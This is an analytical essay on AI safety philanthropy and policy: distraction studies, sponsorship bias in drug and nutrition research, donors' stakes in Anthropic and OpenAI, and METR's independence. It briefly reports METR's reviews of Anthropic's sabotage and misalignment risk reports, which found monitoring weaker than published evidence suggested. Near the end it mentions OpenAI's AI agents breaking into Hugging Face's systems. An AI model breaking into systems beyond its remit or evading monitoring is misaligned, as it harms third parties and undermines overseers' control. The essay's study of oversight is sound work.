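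The usual reply is that governments can regulate both current harms and catastrophic risks from AI. An office that collects reports of serious AI incidents can record a biased benefits system as well as a model that helped someone make a pathogen. The European Union's AI Act restricts AI in hiring and also places duties on developers of the most capable models. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the two are connected, because harms from existing systems can make other existential risks worse. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any source of news would handle a pandemic badly.

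This reply works better for some laws than for others. A bill that covers only the twelve largest developers does nothing for a tenant rejected by a small company's screening software. She needs a different bill, and the same committee may have time for only one.

### Catastrophe headlines and 10,800 readers

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments from 2024 that tested whether reading about AI catastrophe makes people care less about AI's present harms. The experiments included 3,000 Americans in February, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June.

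Some participants saw five headlines, with opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others saw five about immediate harms or five about benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the style would be the same across groups. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

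| Rating after catastrophe headlines | First measured | June replication |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | +0.12* |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | +0.36* | +0.07* |
| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | −0.42* | +0.11* |

\* Not statistically significant after correction for testing many hypotheses.

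The headlines made people somewhat more worried about catastrophe, raising concern by 0.28 points on a five-point scale, or 7% of its range. Concern about immediate harms mostly rose or stayed about the same, and it was already higher than concern about existential harms before people saw the headlines.

The exception is the May experiment, in which people who had read about catastrophe thought immediate harms would matter less, by 0.42 points, or nearly 5% of the scale. The effect only just missed significance after correction for multiple tests, but it may have been chance. Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and if none of them were true, about three would still pass the usual 5% test without a correction. The effect did not reappear in the June experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one.

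*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write, takes the experiments as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". That conclusion goes too far. A participant can raise both ratings at once, but a senator's staff can't spend more hours on catastrophes without taking them from other work, unless someone pays for more staff. The participants also read only what the researchers gave them, whereas a funder can change how many articles get written on each subject. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, likewise treats the experiments as evidence about individuals that doesn't settle whether funding and regulatory attention are diverted.

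Whether AI safety grants take money from work on other AI harms, such as discrimination, depends on where the money would otherwise have gone. Coefficient Giving also funds global health, so its AI safety grants probably compete more with mosquito nets than with work on discrimination. The grants are more likely to draw researchers away from that work. Only so many computer scientists want to work on AI policy, and a student who could study either biased hiring software or loss of control has a reason to choose the subject with more fellowships.

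### Funders with other priorities

Humanity AI, a joint effort of ten foundations, is the largest attempt to fund a different agenda. Its founders were mainly concerned about AI companies' influence. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said the stakes were too high to leave decisions to "a handful of companies and leaders within them", according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Commit $500 Million to Curb AI Developers’ Influence* (2025).

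The coalition has been slow to distribute its joint money. In May 2026 it awarded its first $8 million and set aside another $10 million for an open call, according to the Mellon Foundation's *Humanity AI Announces More Than $18 Million in New Grants* (2026). Together, these sums are less than 4% of the $500 million pledged, although the ten foundations may be spending much of the rest through their own grants. The open call offers between $75,000 and $1 million for projects in education, work and culture (Humanity AI, *Open Call for Proposals*, 2026). A teachers' group could use the money to draw up rules for AI in schools, or a group of workers could use it to fight surveillance by their employer. Research-only projects can't apply, so the call won't create many rivals to the think tanks that safety funders support.

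The European AI & Society Fund's *18 funding partners pledge €10million to redirect AI* reports €13.6 million in awards to public-interest groups since 2020. The OpenAI Foundation, which controls one of the companies these funders want to restrain, gave $50 million to 163 community non-profits in October 2026 alone (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The recipients may spend the money as they like, but the programme is meant to help them explore uses of AI and has little to do with regulating it.

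None of this comes close to changing the balance of philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments in August 2026 alone were almost 20 times what Humanity AI's joint fund has announced so far. The gap in political strength is smaller, because unions and civil rights groups have members, dues and long experience with legislators.

The change is easier to see in which groups work together. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a joint statement of principles with unions, churches, and conservative and progressive groups (Hardin, 2026, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human*). *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) covers present harms and loss of control, and its signatories include the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and PauseAI. In September more than 50 organisations launched the Pro-Human AI Coalition to coordinate policy work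 and campaigns. Its steering committee includes the Future of Life Institute and Omidyar, a member of Humanity AI.

Safety groups have their own reasons to talk about present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), who work for advocacy and campaign organisations, tested messages and found that public concern about AI rises when people hear about jobs, relationships and mental health. They argue that campaigns about extinction have not mobilised people for long. A group could act on these findings by working for a law to protect workers, or it could feature workers in its advertisements while still lobbying for the same rules on frontier models.

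The coalition, which includes Coefficient's grantee Americans for Responsible Innovation, is too new for anyone to know which its members will do.

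## What is known about sponsorship bias in research

Sponsorship bias is a systematic tendency of research to favour its funder's interests. Researchers have measured it best in trials of drugs and medical devices, because companies pay for many of these trials and most published reports name the funder. The usual method is to collect many trials, sort them by funder and compare how often each group's results favour the product.

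In 2017, Andreas Lundh, Lisa Bero and three colleagues combined the results of 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies with other studies. They wrote the review, *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, for Cochrane, an international network that assesses medical evidence. The papers covered more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as other studies to find that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable overall conclusions.

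Suppose 50 of every 100 independently funded studies favour a drug. If company-sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to favour it, 63 or 64 of every 100 would do so. About 50 of those would have favoured the drug whoever funded them, and nobody can tell which are the other 13 or 14. A reader who ignores every sponsored study therefore loses many results that an independent team would also have found.

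The ratio can't apply everywhere, because if 80 of 100 independent studies were favourable, it would imply 102 favourable studies out of 100 sponsored ones. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that 92% of the trials funded only by industry favoured the sponsor's product, against 80% of those with mixed funding. That ratio is only 1.15 because, with 80% as the baseline, it could not exceed 1.25.

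Standard quality checks did not explain the gap. These checks include whether a trial assigned patients to treatments at random and whether it kept patients and doctors from knowing who was getting the drug (blinding). Sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most checks, and better on blinding. A legislator's aide therefore can't rule out bias by confirming that a sponsored study used sound methods.

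### Effexor against Prozac

Some of the Cochrane gap may reflect which drugs companies choose to test, since they have good reason to spend money on drugs that work. Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, avoided this problem by comparing trials of the same psychiatric drugs under different sponsors. For example, Wyeth, which made the antidepressant Effexor, paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding.

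Across all the drugs studied, a drug looked 49% more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. Its chance of being the best drug in the trial was also higher, at about 67% instead of 39%. Companies tested better drugs and chose weaker rivals, but the sponsorship effect remained when trials compared the same drugs. Comparing trials of the same drugs removes much of the selection, as does comparing each company and nonprofit with itself in *Hall of Mirrors*.

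Most of the sponsorship effect came from selective publication. Suppose a company runs 20 honest trials of a drug that is exactly as good as its rival, and each drug wins ten. The company publishes nine of its ten wins and three of its ten losses. Doctors will see 12 trials, 75% of which favour the company's drug, and they won't find a mistake in any of them. Oostrom found a smaller effect among trials registered in advance, which fits this explanation.

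Many industry-funded trials go unpublished, at least at first. Fugh-Berman (2013), in *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs*, cites an analysis of 546 drug trials. Within two years of finishing, 32% of the trials funded entirely by industry had been published, compared with 54% of government-funded trials and 56% of those with nonprofit funding. These figures don't show what the unpublished trials found.

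### How a sponsor can tilt a study

Sponsors can influence research from the start by choosing which questions to study. The University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018) describes a review of 36 articles on this subject by Alice Fabbri and colleagues. Nineteen showed that companies favour research on things they can sell. Food companies, for instance, tend to study single nutrients, which they can add to a product, rather than whole diets. Seven more used internal documents from industries such as tobacco and sugar, and described companies building research agendas that would support their policy positions and protect them in court.

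In another paper, Fabbri examined research funded by Coca-Cola and Mars and found that more than 40% of it was about physical activity. Even if every one of those studies were accurate, a health minister who relied on them would hear a lot about exercise and not much about sugar.

Researchers disagree about whether companies have skewed research as a whole. *Whose shoulders is health research standing on?* notes that some authors found no significant skew in university research, and criticises both sides for relying on interviews, surveys and case studies. Fabbri provides strong evidence of what companies pay for, but weaker evidence on whether researchers studied sugar less as a result.

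A trial's result can also depend on what the drug or food is compared with. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a 2006 overview in which most industry-funded trials tested a drug against a placebo, another drug from the same company or a different dose of the same drug. Such trials can't show that a competitor's drug is better. In a review of red meat and heart disease, López-Moreno (2025) found mostly neutral results when trials compared red meat with other animal protein, and mostly unfavourable results when they compared it with plant protein.

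Sponsors can also change which outcome a trial treats as its main one. The National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023) summarises a workshop at which Bero described the case of gabapentin, a drug that its maker tested for nerve pain. Seven of 19 industry-sponsored trials were never published. In some of the others, the company had replaced the main outcome it originally planned to measure with one that gave a statistically significant result.

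Outside academics are often poorly placed to prevent sponsorship bias. *Sponsors' participation in conduct and reporting of industry trials* (Lundh, Krogsbøll and Gøtzsche, 2012) examined 69 industry-sponsored trials published in *The Lancet* and found only one in which academics entered the data without the sponsor or a contractor taking part.

Finally, sponsorship can affect how a study's conclusions are worded. In the Cochrane review, sponsored studies' conclusions matched their results 0.83 times as often as other studies' did. If the two matched in 90 of 100 other studies, they would match in about 75 of 100 sponsored ones. This matters for policy because busy readers may read only the conclusions.

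### Meat, statins and some weaker results

Estimates of sponsorship bias in nutrition research vary. Teimouri, Sievert and colleagues (2026), in *Is Meat Industry Affiliation Associated With Study Conclusion in Nutrition Research?*, collected 500 studies of meat and health and classified their conclusions before checking who had funded them. Of the 63 studies with meat-industry funding, 75% reached conclusions favourable to meat, compared with 10% of independently funded studies.

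The abstract's claim that studies with any industry tie were "16 times more likely" to be favourable is based on an odds ratio of 16.4, which overstates the difference in likelihood. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so they rise much faster than the chance itself when that chance is high. Going by the percentages, industry-funded studies were about seven times as likely to favour meat. Even that is probably too high an estimate of bias, because the researchers adjusted for study design and quality, but funders may also choose different topics. An industry group may pay for studies of protein in the diet while a cancer charity pays for studies of tumours, and both sets of studies can be accurate.

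An earlier meta-analysis of 340 studies, *Association of Industry Sponsorship With Outcomes of Nutrition Studies* (2016), found that industry-sponsored studies reached favourable conclusions 1.31 times as often as others, but the difference was not statistically significant (confidence interval 0.99 to 1.72). The ratio is almost the same as in drug trials but less precise, so the result is weak evidence of bias, though it supports bias more than it supports the absence of bias. *A Meta-Epidemiological Study of Positive Results in Clinical Nutrition Research* cites an analysis that found a smaller effect, with industry-funded studies reporting 3.2% more positive findings.

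Surprisingly, *Nonindustry-Sponsored Preclinical Studies on Statins Yield Greater Efficacy Estimates Than Industry-Sponsored Studies* found that animal studies of these cholesterol-lowering drugs reported larger benefits when they had no industry funding. Yet 18 of the 19 industry-funded studies reached conclusions that favoured the statin, compared with 21 of the 28 others. The industry-funded estimates may be smaller because exaggerated results could lead a company to waste money on expensive human trials. The company may still want the published paper to sound encouraging.

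Bero co-wrote the Cochrane review, Fabbri's review, the 2016 nutrition meta-analysis and the statin study, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four separate teams would be. Two of the four did not find what a critic of industry might have hoped, which is some reassurance. But the workshop proceedings say the 2016 meta-analysis found an association with sponsorship, a stronger result than its abstract reports.

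### Climate groups and their donors

AI safety grantees are more like think tanks than drug laboratories, and the largest study of how money relates to think tanks' output concerns climate change. The epidemiologist David Michaels told the National Academies workshop that fossil-fuel companies knew from their own research what greenhouse gases would do, and still funded groups that called the science unsettled.

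For a 2016 study, Yale sociologist Justin Farrell gathered more than 40,000 texts produced between 1993 and 2013 by 164 organisations in the movement against climate action. He recorded which organisations had links to money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family foundations, and used software to sort the texts into topics by finding words that tend to occur together. Groups with corporate funding were more likely to produce polarising material about climate change. Their choice of topics also differed from that of groups without it, and the difference changed over time.

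Farrell reads this as evidence that the money influenced the content, but the donors could also have picked groups that were already moving in that direction. A topic model can't distinguish between these explanations. His sample included only one side of the debate, and he used two donors as a proxy for corporate funding in general. A group that looked unfunded may have received company money through a donor-advised fund.

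### Funders with nothing to sell

The evidence on bias from nonprofit funders is thin. The Cochrane review can't measure this bias because nonprofits and governments funded most of the studies in its comparison group. If charity-funded studies were biased against drugs, the review would have counted that as part of the companies' bias. *Strengthening the Reporting of Observational Studies in Epidemiology (STROBE)*, a guide for authors, mentions examples of undue influence by governments and nonprofits, but these don't show how common such influence is.

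Safety foundations also differ from drug companies in that some of them expect research to find that a product is dangerous. The nearest parallel is a set of reviews on whether diet drinks affect weight, which *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* (Mandrioli, Kearns and Bero, 2016) sorted by funder.

| Who paid for the review | Reviews | Conclusion unfavourable to diet drinks |
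|---|---|---|
| Artificial sweetener industry | 4 | 0 |
| Sugar and water industries | 4 | 4 |
| Others, or no funder named | 23 | 8 |

All four reviews funded by sugar and water companies were unfavourable. The chance of that would have been about 1.5% if they had been like the 23 other reviews. So sponsors who want unfavourable findings about a product seem able to get them, perhaps just by hiring reviewers who already expect them. But four reviews is a very small sample, and these sponsors had a commercial interest in the result.

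Bero doubts that beliefs bias research the way money does. At the workshop, she said there was no evidence that being a vegetarian influences nutrition research more than a financial conflict does. The National Academies held that workshop with money from two foundations, though nothing suggests they influenced her remarks. Her point doesn't rule out bias in foundation-funded research, because a researcher whose salary depends on the next grant has a financial interest in pleasing the foundation, even if the foundation will never make a profit.

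How much a foundation minds unwelcome findings probably depends on why it funded the research. The Gates Foundation needed accurate findings about its teacher programme to decide what to fund next, but a foundation that commissions a report to persuade Congress has less use for unfavourable findings. AI safety foundations fund both kinds of work, and a report released a week before a vote warrants more skepticism than a study of which safety technique works best.

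A nonprofit funder can itself be backed by industry, as is the International Life Sciences Institute, a nutrition nonprofit. Emails analysed in *Pushing partnerships* suggest that the institute promoted industry positions while presenting itself as neutral. Mandrioli and colleagues counted it as part of the sweetener industry.

### AI forecasts, surveys and polls

Most research on AI policy gives researchers more freedom to choose their assumptions than a drug trial does. It is more like studies of whether a drug is worth its price, where researchers build a model and have to assume things they can't measure. Among the statin studies reviewed in *When Are Statins Cost-Effective in Cardiovascular Prevention?*, none of the 54 funded by companies reached a neutral or unfavourable conclusion, while 13 of the 35 others did.

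Suppose a bill would make twelve AI companies report serious incidents. An industry-funded economist assumes that each company needs 50 extra staff at $300,000 a year and estimates a total annual cost of $180 million. A safety-funded economist assumes five staff each and gets $18 million. Both can defend their assumption. Forecasts of when AI will reach some level of ability, or how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, depend on many such assumptions, and often nobody can check the forecasts before the vote.

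AI companies that test their own models have the same choices as drug companies. They pick the tasks and the rival models for comparison, and they decide which results to publish. An outside researcher may also need a company's permission to study an unreleased model, so the company can affect research it doesn't fund.

Survey results also depend on how questions are worded. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that Open Philanthropy has funded, surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI venues. When they asked some for the probability that future AI advances would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, the median answer was 5%. When they asked others for the probability that *human inability to control* advanced AI would cause the same outcome, the median was 10%.

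The second event is one way for the first to happen, so it should not be rated more likely, but mentioning loss of control apparently made it easier to imagine. AI Impacts published both figures, but an advocate can truthfully tell a senator that the typical expert puts the risk at one in ten, and an opponent can say one in twenty.

Advocates who commission opinion polls can choose the wording and decide whether to release the result. Changing the wording can shift the result far more than repeating the same poll and releasing only the most favorable result. If half the public supports a bill, the best of five polls of 1,000 people each will show about 52% support on average. "Should AI companies have to test for dangerous abilities?" and "Should a new state agency decide which AI models companies may release?" could both describe the same bill. Campaigners such as Trippenbach and colleagues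 test messages to learn which ones persuade people. This is sensible for an advertisement, but a poll that uses the most persuasive message as its question no longer measures what the public thought beforehand.

Direct evidence about sponsors of AI research has tended to concern who receives funding. In 2021 Mohamed Abdalla and Moustafa Abdalla compared large technology companies' funding of academics with the tobacco industry's, and documented how common such funding was among computer scientists at leading universities. Their work establishes a conflict of interest but does not show that it changed any findings. The argument that funders bias AI policy research therefore relies heavily on evidence from medicine and nutrition, and the ratio of 1.27 should not be applied to a think tank's report on AI.

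A better test would take one question that many groups have studied, such as how much AI models help an amateur make a pathogen. Coders who didn't know who funded each study would classify its results and conclusions separately. Researchers would then compare studies funded by AI companies, by safety foundations and by neither. Studies in the last group would be the hardest to find, since the people who know enough to run one often work for an AI company or depend on a safety grant.

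## Funders whose wealth comes from AI companies

Several of the largest AI safety donors own or have owned shares in the companies that their grantees study and want governments to regulate. If those companies do well, the donors have more to give away. Critics say this can lead to regulatory capture, in which rules are shaped to serve the regulated industry, or some firms in it, at the public's expense.

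### From OpenAI's board to Anthropic's shares

Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017 came with a board seat for a few years but no shares. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran Open Philanthropy, took the seat. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that Dario Amodei, an OpenAI researcher, was one of its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela.

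In 2021 the Amodeis and five others founded Anthropic. Tallinn led its first large funding round, and Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, also invested. Karnofsky, by then Daniela Amodei's husband, joined Anthropic's technical staff in January 2025 (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). Later that year he co-wrote *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), in which the company assessed the danger from its own models.

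*One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times article from 19 November 2026, the day Anthropic's shares began trading. According to the Times, Moskovitz had been a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board. In early 2025 he and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally from selling them. Their spokesman would not name the nonprofit.

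The X user kevinnbass (2026) says Good Ventures holds the stake, in a long post presented as an audit of Anthropic's finances. The post values the stake at $500 million in early 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. Those figures are consistent with each other, since Anthropic's value rose about 16-fold, from $60 billion in February 2025 to $965 billion in June 2026, according to Fortune (2026). The same rise would turn $500 million into about $8 billion, before allowing for new shares. At the $1.5 trillion valuation of the November listing, the stake would be worth roughly $12 billion. None of this shows who owns the shares, but Good Ventures' tax return for 2025 could, because a private foundation has to list its investments.

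Funders who care more about present harms have also sought a stake in Anthropic. Mike Kubzansky of Omidyar Network, a member of Humanity AI, describes his attempts in ImpactAlpha's *With stakes in Anthropic, impact investors seek a seat*. He offered Anthropic an investor who cared about its mission as well as returns. He missed one funding round, but then heard that FTX, Bankman-Fried's bankrupt exchange, was selling nearly 30 million Anthropic shares.

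### Pledges, matched gifts and a benefit fund

Much larger sums may follow. Anthropic's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, values that pledge at $112 billion at the listing price, which would leave the founders about $28 billion.

Anthropic also matched its early employees' donations three to one, so an employee who gave $1 million could direct $4 million to charity. *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* (Olson, 2026) reports that about half the staff take part in some form of donation matching. Many employees can't sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, so this money has paid for little of the advocacy so far. But groups that hope to receive some of it already have a reason not to offend Anthropic's staff.

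In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic itself also commits 5% of its shares to an Anthropic Public Benefit Fund, subject to stockholders' approval. The board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. Anthropic wholly owns the fund, which is a limited liability company and not a charity. The company promises not to use the fund's Anthropic shares for lobbying or political giving. That promise still allows funding for think tanks, since the law treats most of their work as research. It also doesn't cover the rest of Anthropic's money, some of which already pays for lobbyists.

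None of these pledges is reserved for AI safety. The fund's announcement gives AI's effect on jobs as an example of what the fund might address, and global health and animal welfare charities hope for money from the staff.

### When the shares halve

Suppose a foundation has $20 billion, half of it in AI shares, and spends 5% of its assets a year. Its budget is $1 billion. If AI shares halve, its assets fall to $15 billion and its budget to $750 million. If AI shares double, the budget rises to $1.5 billion. In general,

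change in budget = share of assets in AI × change in AI share prices.

A foundation with only a tenth of its assets in AI would lose 5% of its budget in the same crash.

The three largest AI fortunes intended for public benefit are almost entirely in one company's shares. The table shows what each could spend in a year at a 5% rate. That rate is the legal minimum for a private foundation, but the requirement doesn't apply to any of these three.

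| Source of money | Company's value halves | No change | Company's value rises by half |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic co-founders' pledge | $2.8B | $5.6B | $8.4B |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $1.9B | $3.8B | $7.9B |
| OpenAI Foundation | $5.5B | $11.1B | $16.6B |

The figures assume starting valuations of $1.5 trillion for Anthropic and $852 billion for OpenAI, which was OpenAI's last valuation according to Fortune. The benefit fund's value more than doubles in the last column because its stake would grow from 5% to 7% of a more valuable company, if the baseline is $1.5 trillion and the board approves the increase.

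A 20% fall in Anthropic's shares would cut the founders' potential giving by $1.1 billion a year, more than Coefficient Giving is expected to spend on AI safety in 2026. Foundations can give grantees more time to plan for such a loss by basing their budgets on a three-year average of their assets. But if a foundation held only one company's shares, and those shares halved and stayed down, its budget would still fall 17% below its original level in the first year, 33% in the second and 50% in the third.

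### The OpenAI Foundation

The OpenAI Foundation has a more direct conflict of interest than any other funder in the field because it controls the company whose shares it holds. It owns 26% of OpenAI and appoints the company's board. All but one of the foundation's board members also sit on that board, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026), so nearly the same people run OpenAI and decide whether to fund its critics.

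The $130 billion in that headline, which Olson still used in October, is 26% of an old valuation of $500 billion. At a valuation of $852 billion, the stake is worth about $222 billion. The foundation is legally a public charity, so it doesn't have to pay out 5% of its assets a year. If that rule had applied to the $167 billion it held at the end of 2025, it would have owed about $8.4 billion, some 200 times what it gave away that year.

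Bret Taylor, who chairs OpenAI's board, presents the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation's financial tie to the company as an advantage. He wrote that the more the company succeeds, "the more the nonprofit's equity stake will be worth", and the more it can give. That is true, but it also creates a conflict of interest, because a rule that cut OpenAI's profits would also reduce what the foundation can give.

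There is some evidence on whether the foundation's grants buy silence. PICO California, a network of faith and community groups, belongs to a coalition that campaigns for the foundation to be more independent of the company. PICO received $450,000 in general support, with only the usual charity limits on advocacy, and its director said it would stay in the coalition. But PICO had publicly taken a side before it got the money, so leaving would have been embarrassing. A group that had not yet spoken could stay quiet without anyone noticing. OpenAI also subpoenaed members of the coalition in its lawsuit with Elon Musk, asking about their funding and internal communications. Several saw this as intimidation, and the subpoenas may have discouraged other groups more than the grant reassured them.

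### The capture argument

The argument that AI safety funding serves AI companies can hold even if everyone involved is honest. A law that required every AI developer to spend $20 million a year on tests and reports would cost Anthropic about 0.03% of its annual revenue, based on its revenue of $16.8 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*). The same law would cost a start-up with $100 million in annual revenue 20% of that revenue. It would therefore protect Anthropic from competition by the start-up, even if the legislators who wrote it had never thought about either company.

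Warnings about an AI model's dangers can also advertise the model. A bank that is warned a new model can break into its computers learns that the model is very good at finding security flaws, and may want to buy it for defence.

The organisations that check Anthropic's models may depend on donors who hold its shares. If an evaluator's report lowered the share price, it would also shrink the budget that supports the evaluator's field. Donors who sincerely believe that Anthropic is the most careful developer fund people who share their view of the dangers, and can fund more of them as the shares rise.

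Many AI safety bills cover only the largest developers, which weakens the argument about costs. Such a law costs a start-up nothing until it grows large enough to be covered, and OpenAI and Google can pay for the tests as easily as Anthropic can. The argument about evaluators doesn't depend on how a bill is drafted.

If the whole argument is right, donors would have become interested in AI risk after they had shares to protect. Grantees would side with Anthropic when it wants a weaker bill than other safety advocates do, evaluators would become more lenient as the shares gain value, and Anthropic would sound most alarmed when it has something to sell.

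The first prediction fails because Open Philanthropy was funding work on AI risk in 2017, four years before Anthropic existed. Its spending on the subject did grow quickly as Anthropic's value rose, but AI systems were also becoming much more capable, which would worry even a donor with no shares.

The evidence on whether alarm about AI benefits AI companies is mixed. In September 2026, two months before the listing, Amodei published an essay calling on the industry to slow the pace of frontier AI. The prospectus that followed in October was much calmer. Mowshowitz, a writer who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone, complains that it mentions existential risk only briefly and plays down the danger. If alarm helped sell shares, the company would have had reason to stress the danger in its prospectus. But lawyers write prospectuses cautiously, and alarm that doesn't attract investors might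 still influence customers or senators.

According to Mowshowitz, the prospectus also makes clear that Anthropic will not slow down alone. A company that wanted to hold back its rivals would take this position, but so would one that sincerely feared a race, because stopping alone would only make it fall behind.

### Positions on bills

Safety groups and Anthropic have often disagreed about how strict a law should be, including over licences in 2023 and California's SB 1047 in 2024. Anthropic asked the legislature to weaken SB 1047, mainly by limiting the state's power to act against a developer before any harm had occurred. After amendments, Anthropic told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but it was still much less enthusiastic than the bill's sponsors.

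Encode co-sponsored and Anthropic endorsed SB 53, the 2025 California law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. The bill was milder than SB 1047, so it was consistent with Anthropic's earlier objections.

The latest disagreement concerns Anthropic's draft federal bill, which leaked in 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the draft as a variation on another proposal, the Frontier Act, stronger in some ways and weaker in others. Mowshowitz thinks the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing, because it would have overridden so much state law. He criticised the company despite his link to an early Anthropic investor through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, for which he has helped choose grants.

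This record counts against the prediction that grantees repeat Anthropic's positions. The capture argument could still hold, because groups with stricter demands can make a company's proposal look moderate, as Haines thought militants had done for moderate civil rights groups. Anthropic could then benefit from critics who sincerely want stricter rules than it does. But if both agreement and disagreement with Anthropic count as signs of capture, grantees' positions on bills can't test the theory.

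Support for chip export controls is harder to interpret. Many safety grantees favor the controls, and so does Anthropic, which buys chips and competes with Chinese developers. The controls reduce Nvidia's sales and slow some of Anthropic's rivals. Donors who hold Anthropic shares have reason to favor them on the basis of both their stated concerns and their financial interests, so the grantees' support is weak evidence of which mattered.

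### METR's reviews

METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced AI systems could escape their developers' control, is a better test case because it evaluates Anthropic directly. It reviewed Anthropic's risk reports four times between October 2025 and November 2026, while the company's value rose steeply.

The first was METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), which assessed the report Karnofsky helped write. In March 2026, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly. It also suggested further analysis in some places.

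The October 2026 review was much tougher. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk of catastrophe as low, but mainly because its models were not yet capable enough rather than because its safeguards were good. They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, they thought its monitoring looked weaker than the published evidence suggested.

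In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk had been low, but found it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

METR published the first of these reviews six days before Anthropic filed its prospectus, and the second two weeks before the shares began trading. This timing makes the reviews more informative, because an evaluator protecting the share price would have waited or used softer words.

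But METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion both times, and a reassuring verdict is more convincing from a reviewer who also finds fault. The models had also grown more powerful since March, so an unchanged standard could have produced harsher reviews. Anthropic also had the right to veto the October review or redact any part of it. It did neither, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed no conclusions before publication, but under such terms the public sees only the reviews that the company allows.

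### Who pays METR

The X post also says that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll". METR says it has never accepted money from AI companies and can't take donations from employees of frontier developers, or donations made at their direction. Its policy used to be less strict. Its founder, Beth Barnes, once wrote on a forum for effective altruists that METR was open to gifts from individual employees other than senior decision-makers, as long as they supplied less than half its funding. The current policy rules out much of the money that Anthropic's listing will make available.

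METR does not name Coefficient Giving or Good Ventures among its supporters. It does name the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at TED. *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports that the initiative funded METR's plans that year to test whether AI systems can act as autonomous agents. METR also lists Pew, the Packard Foundation and the British government's AI Security Institute. Those three would survive Anthropic's failure, so the post is wrong to treat all of METR's funders as sources of Anthropic money.

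METR's funding rule excludes employees of AI companies but not investors in them. Its supporters include Schmidt Sciences, which Eric Schmidt co-founded, and it takes grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which advises Jaan Tallinn on his giving. Schmidt and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic. METR also takes money from a pooled fund at Longview, which has received a large grant from Open Philanthropy. METR names its supporters but not the amounts they give, so readers can't tell how much of its budget comes from investors in AI companies.

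*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it isn't. Gyges claims that METR's recent funding includes $10 million from a RAND programme that Coefficient Giving paid for. He suspects that everyone expected the money to end up at METR, but admits he can't prove it. He also points out that METR accepts free tokens (credits for using AI companies' models), which the companies sell for cash. METR discloses the tokens, which matter more as access than as income, because METR can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission.

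Gyges is more convincing when he turns from money to personal ties and power, which would still be problems if all of METR's funding came from Pew. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. One of its researchers, Ajeya Cotra, used to make AI safety grants at Open Philanthropy. METR told journalists that it had about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its regulator, Anthropic can also end the arrangement.

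### Redwood Research and OpenAI's agents

After OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI brought in two outside organisations to investigate. One was Redwood Research, which had a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving. Stan (2026) argues in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that independent scrutiny of AI companies now depends on those companies' valuations.

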